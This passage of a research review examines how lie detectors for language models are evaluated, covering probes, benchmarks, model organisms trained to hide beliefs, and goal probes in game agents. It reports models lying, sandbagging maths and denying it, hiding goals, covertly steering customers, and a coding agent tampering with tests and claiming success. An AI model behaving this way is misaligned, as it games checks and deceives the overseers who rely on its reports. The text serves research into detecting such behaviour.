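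Another option is to label deception using the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is in little doubt. Smith and colleagues accept this method as sound for current models, whose most sophisticated deception still depends on written reasoning. But a model that deceives without writing about it would be labelled honest. A detector trained on such labels might also learn to recognise talk of deception rather than deception itself.

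Researchers can also try to train a model to hold a belief and lie about it, but checking that the model acquired the belief raises the same problems as with any other model. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. In one family, researchers had trained models to know the user's gender and keep it secret. The version that should have believed the user was female assumed the user was male in 23% of tests on new situations.

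Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents that take actions. A coding agent might tamper with the tests for its program and then report that the program works, so that its actions contradict its words. Such cases are more realistic, but they also have more possible explanations, and many are probably reflexes learned in training.

The remaining option is to train detectors on simple lies and hope that they generalise to strategic deception. Simple methods sometimes generalise surprisingly well, and a direction computed from a single pair of prompts can steer a model reasonably well. Smith and colleagues don't rule this option out, but they object that nobody can currently test whether a detector has generalised, because that would take confirmed cases of strategic deception. In terms of the earlier probability example, we don't know how often good and bad detectors pass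 the available tests, so we can't say how much a pass should raise our confidence.

This matters even if a working detector already exists. Halting a model's deployment is expensive, and a company is unlikely to do it based only on a detector's score without good evidence that the detector works.

### How far detectors generalise between kinds of lie

Researchers can test whether a detector trained on one kind of lie works on another. The best-known detector is a linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The model is given the same factual statement as its own reply to two different instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe learns to use the model's activations to tell which instruction it was given. The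 probe gets no activations from the last five tokens, so its input might cover "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false.

This is about as close to a minimal pair as deception research has come. But the label records which instruction the model received, and an instruction to "pretend" invites role-play.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the probe's AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B was 0.96 to 0.999 on tests such as concealing insider trading. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random deceptive reply above a random honest one, and guessing gives 0.5. The paper also notes that the probe reacts to scenarios that are merely about deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues later found an error in the code that set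 the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

Probes usually do best on the kind of data they were trained on. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked models to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions. Their probes distinguished the two with over 90% accuracy in the best case, but did no better than chance in the smallest models. In the larger models, they found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions related to deception, compared with the eight that Hao and Linzen used to reverse grammatical number in BERT. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that a model arguing for a wrong answer on request may not be deceiving anyone.

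Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.69, and the best single alternative averaged 0.72. When they chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, the average was 0.80. Probes trained on the dataset they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance between 2,000 probes, far more than the layer or the training facts did. Natarajan and colleagues advise developers to decide which kind of deception they are worried about and train a probe for it. That is sensible if developers know the kind in advance, but they might not if a model is hiding something.

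Liars' Bench, a benchmark from Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), covers several kinds of lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that in the benchmark's simplest setting, a reply is a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on four other settings with Mistral Small 3.1. The table gives AUROC for a linear probe trained on other data, at an early and a later layer, and for a probe trained on the setting it was tested on.

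| Setting | What counts as a lie | Trained on other data (early / later layer) | Trained on the same setting (later layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Claiming a false identity, on instruction | 0.76 / 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harmful request, multiple choice | Choosing a wrong answer despite knowing the right one | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.82 |
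| Harmful request, open question | Denying knowledge that the model has | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.95 |

In the last row, the transferred probe usually scored lies as more honest than truthful replies. The probes in the last column did better. They read the model's answer when asked whether it had been deceptive, but this difference in position doesn't explain their advantage, since probes trained elsewhere did no better there, averaging 0.41. Their success doesn't show that they detect lying, because every lie in the last row is a denial and a probe could do well just by recognising denials.

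Some of the labels are also doubtful. Smith and colleagues tried an early version of the multiple-choice setting, in which the user says that a correct answer would help make a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that this was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan, which looks more like an awkward refusal than deception. Kretschmar and colleagues have since toned down the prompts.

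### Models that believe the opposite of what they say

Cooney and colleagues tried to build models whose lies they could verify. They trained Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B to produce 13 model organisms that mention a hidden belief in their chain of thought but deny it in their replies. In one set, the hidden belief is about the user's gender. When the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, a model that believes the user is a woman writes the feminine "allée" rather than "allé". When asked directly about the user's gender, it says it doesn't know.

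The French verb ending is useful evidence because grammar ties it to the belief. On new questions of this kind, the models based on Qwen 3.6 showed the intended belief 78% of the time, and those based on Qwen 3.5 60% of the time. The questions didn't always require the belief, so even a model that held it firmly would score below 100%.

The detectors did much worse on these models than on models that were simply told to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows medians.

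| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |

For the two probes, AUROC fell less than balanced accuracy. The probes could still partly rank lies above honest replies, but their thresholds, set on ordinary conversations, no longer separated the two. A language model that read the chain of thought did best, with a balanced accuracy of 82%. The comparison unfairly favours that model, because Cooney and colleagues had discarded any lie where the chain of thought didn't reveal the belief.

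Labelling a model's statement as deceptive is circular, because showing that the model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test cases from lies that somebody can already detect in at least one setting. The most worrying case would be a model that gave no sign of its real belief anywhere, and it could never qualify as a verified example.

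### Features labelled "deception"

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested SAE features with a party game in which one player has a secret role. The model reads a record of earlier rounds and has to say which side it is on. Lying helps it win. All 38 models they tested lied at least once, though they ran some only twice.

In one study, SAE features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive while a Gemma model lied, and only one feature, about secrecy, was reliably active. Llama 3.3 70B kept lying after more than 100 of its deception-related features were adjusted. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so adjusting features worked for at least some topics.

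DeLeeuw and colleagues cautiously conclude that the labels are wrong or that the SAEs missed the relevant computation. But if the model was only playing a role in the game, inactive deception features might be the correct result. Agreement doesn't have this ambiguity, because "is" where "are" belongs is an error whether or not the model is playing a role.

Other studies choose rules that make labelling easy. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026), a model counts as deceptive whenever it doesn't reveal a secret key, so even an open refusal would count as deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), GPT-4o labels each reply as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and the researchers remove the ambiguous ones. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes the cases on which a detector would be most likely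 to fail.

### The case that current labels are good enough

Hollinsworth and colleagues make the strongest case that deception can be labelled as reliably as agreement. They define a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false, and train their probes mainly on cases where the conversation contains the truth, such as when a tool returns a result and the model then misreports it. Anyone who reads the whole conversation can check the label, which makes it much more like a label for agreement. They collected 163,016 such examples and estimate, by comparing the labels with the judgements of Claude Fable 5, that 0.74% are labelled wrongly.

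They then tested the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the conversation. In one test, they took exam questions that a model had answered the same way all ten times and gave it a hint that made it change its answer. The best probes separated changed answers from unchanged ones almost perfectly in most models. In another test, Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions, and every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

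The third test used eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of these models and 0.81 and 0.83 on two others. These results are much better than Cooney and colleagues', which suggests that more varied training data and more flexible probes help a good deal. However, the probe's median AUROC of 0.91 was no higher than that of a simple baseline, which was to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities of an admission and a denial. The models may therefore be hiding their goals only weakly.

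The probe's one clear failure was on a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose and deny it, where it scored only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the label was probably wrong, because the model may not have believed in that conversation that it had such a goal. When they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, the score rose to 0.93. But in Cooney and colleagues' tests, models of this type had reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions. Both findings could be right, since Hollinsworth and colleagues had removed the chain of thought. Still, a test is less demanding if researchers can explain a failure by revising the label.

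They ran into the same issue with a model they had trained to steer business customers, but not free users, towards a particular cloud provider. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of having a hidden goal when it was talking to business customers, but only 2% when it was talking to free users. They suggest that the model may sincerely believe it has no hidden goal when it talks to free users. Some other researchers count a model as lying if it holds the contrary belief in any context, and by that definition the probe missed nearly all of the model's lies to free users.

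How reliable the labels need to be depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is at least a 95% chance it does not believe it has a particular goal. Known falsehoods and written reasoning seem good enough as labels for the weak hope, which only requires a detector to pick up something that often accompanies lying, but they don't seem good enough for the strong hope.

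### What weak labels do to research on human lies

Researchers who study human lies have the same problem, even though people certainly have beliefs and motives. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of attempts to detect lies from text. Average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, and large language models did no better than much simpler methods. Only 12% of the reports used statements that researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of a video. In another 38%, researchers told people to lie or be truthful but couldn't check each statement. In 26%, they inferred the labels from something else, such as a court's decision or a rater's impression.

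Reported accuracy varied with label quality. After allowing for other differences between studies, accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher for labels from unchecked instructions than for verifiable statements, and 5.2 points lower for labels that researchers inferred from a plausible indicator such as a verdict. Accuracy appeared to be 69.4 points lower with the weakest labels, but nearly all of those labels came from one type of online data, and Loconte and colleagues warn that the effects of label quality and data type can't be separated.

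Weak labels can therefore make a detector look better or worse than it is. Instructing people to lie may inflate accuracy because it makes lies and truths more distinct than in ordinary life. Many deception probes are trained on models instructed to lie, so their scores could be too high for a similar reason.

### Goals and plans that researchers can check

Goals are hard to label for many of the same reasons as deception, but in a simple game the designers set the goal and can observe every move. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a small network that had learned the game by trial and error planned ahead.

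Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, in which direction the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. The labels came from what the agent went on to do, so they were certain once the game was over. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board itself. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

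Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plans. In each of 200 levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and it normally took the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its direction for the desired move at the start of the long one. In the last layer, this made the agent take the long route and solve the level 98.8% of the time. A similar change to a box's route worked 80.6% of the time. Random directions of the same size worked 27.8% of the time for the agent's route and 4.1% for the box's. Unlike DAS, the probes were not trained on the effects of interventions, so they could not have learned from them a direction that simply forced the result.

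An earlier study of the same type of network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that most of its probes had little effect on behaviour and only the one for box directions had a strong effect. When the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually made and followed a better one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later worked out part of the mechanism from the weights. Plans grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and negative values at obstacles spread back along a blocked path until another path can replace it. Bush and colleagues had seen the same search from both ends in the plans they decoded.

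These results are more complete than any available for deception, but they concern plans rather than goals. The label describes what the agent will do next in this level. A goal also determines what the agent would do in other circumstances. For that part, researchers relied on knowing what the training had rewarded.

Results for a language model are less clear. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate text mazes with the goal square marked. On 11-by-11 mazes, a non-linear probe correctly identified 75.7% of the squares from the model's activations, while a linear probe identified only 39.1%. The decoded goal position was on average less than two squares from the true one. After the model had reasoned, a probe predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with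 25% for guessing. The best probe predicted the next five moves correctly in only 7% of cases.

Arghal and colleagues also compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on that map, but about 87% were optimal in the real maze. The decoded map is therefore at best an imprecise version of whatever the model was using. Replacing activations changed the model's moves only when the researchers replaced them in every layer at once, so they haven't shown which representations guide those moves.

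The researchers also placed a useless key in some mazes. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its poor moves were towards the key. The only goal in the prompt was to reach the goal square, but the key still influenced the model. Researchers therefore can't assume that a goal they write is the only thing guiding the model.
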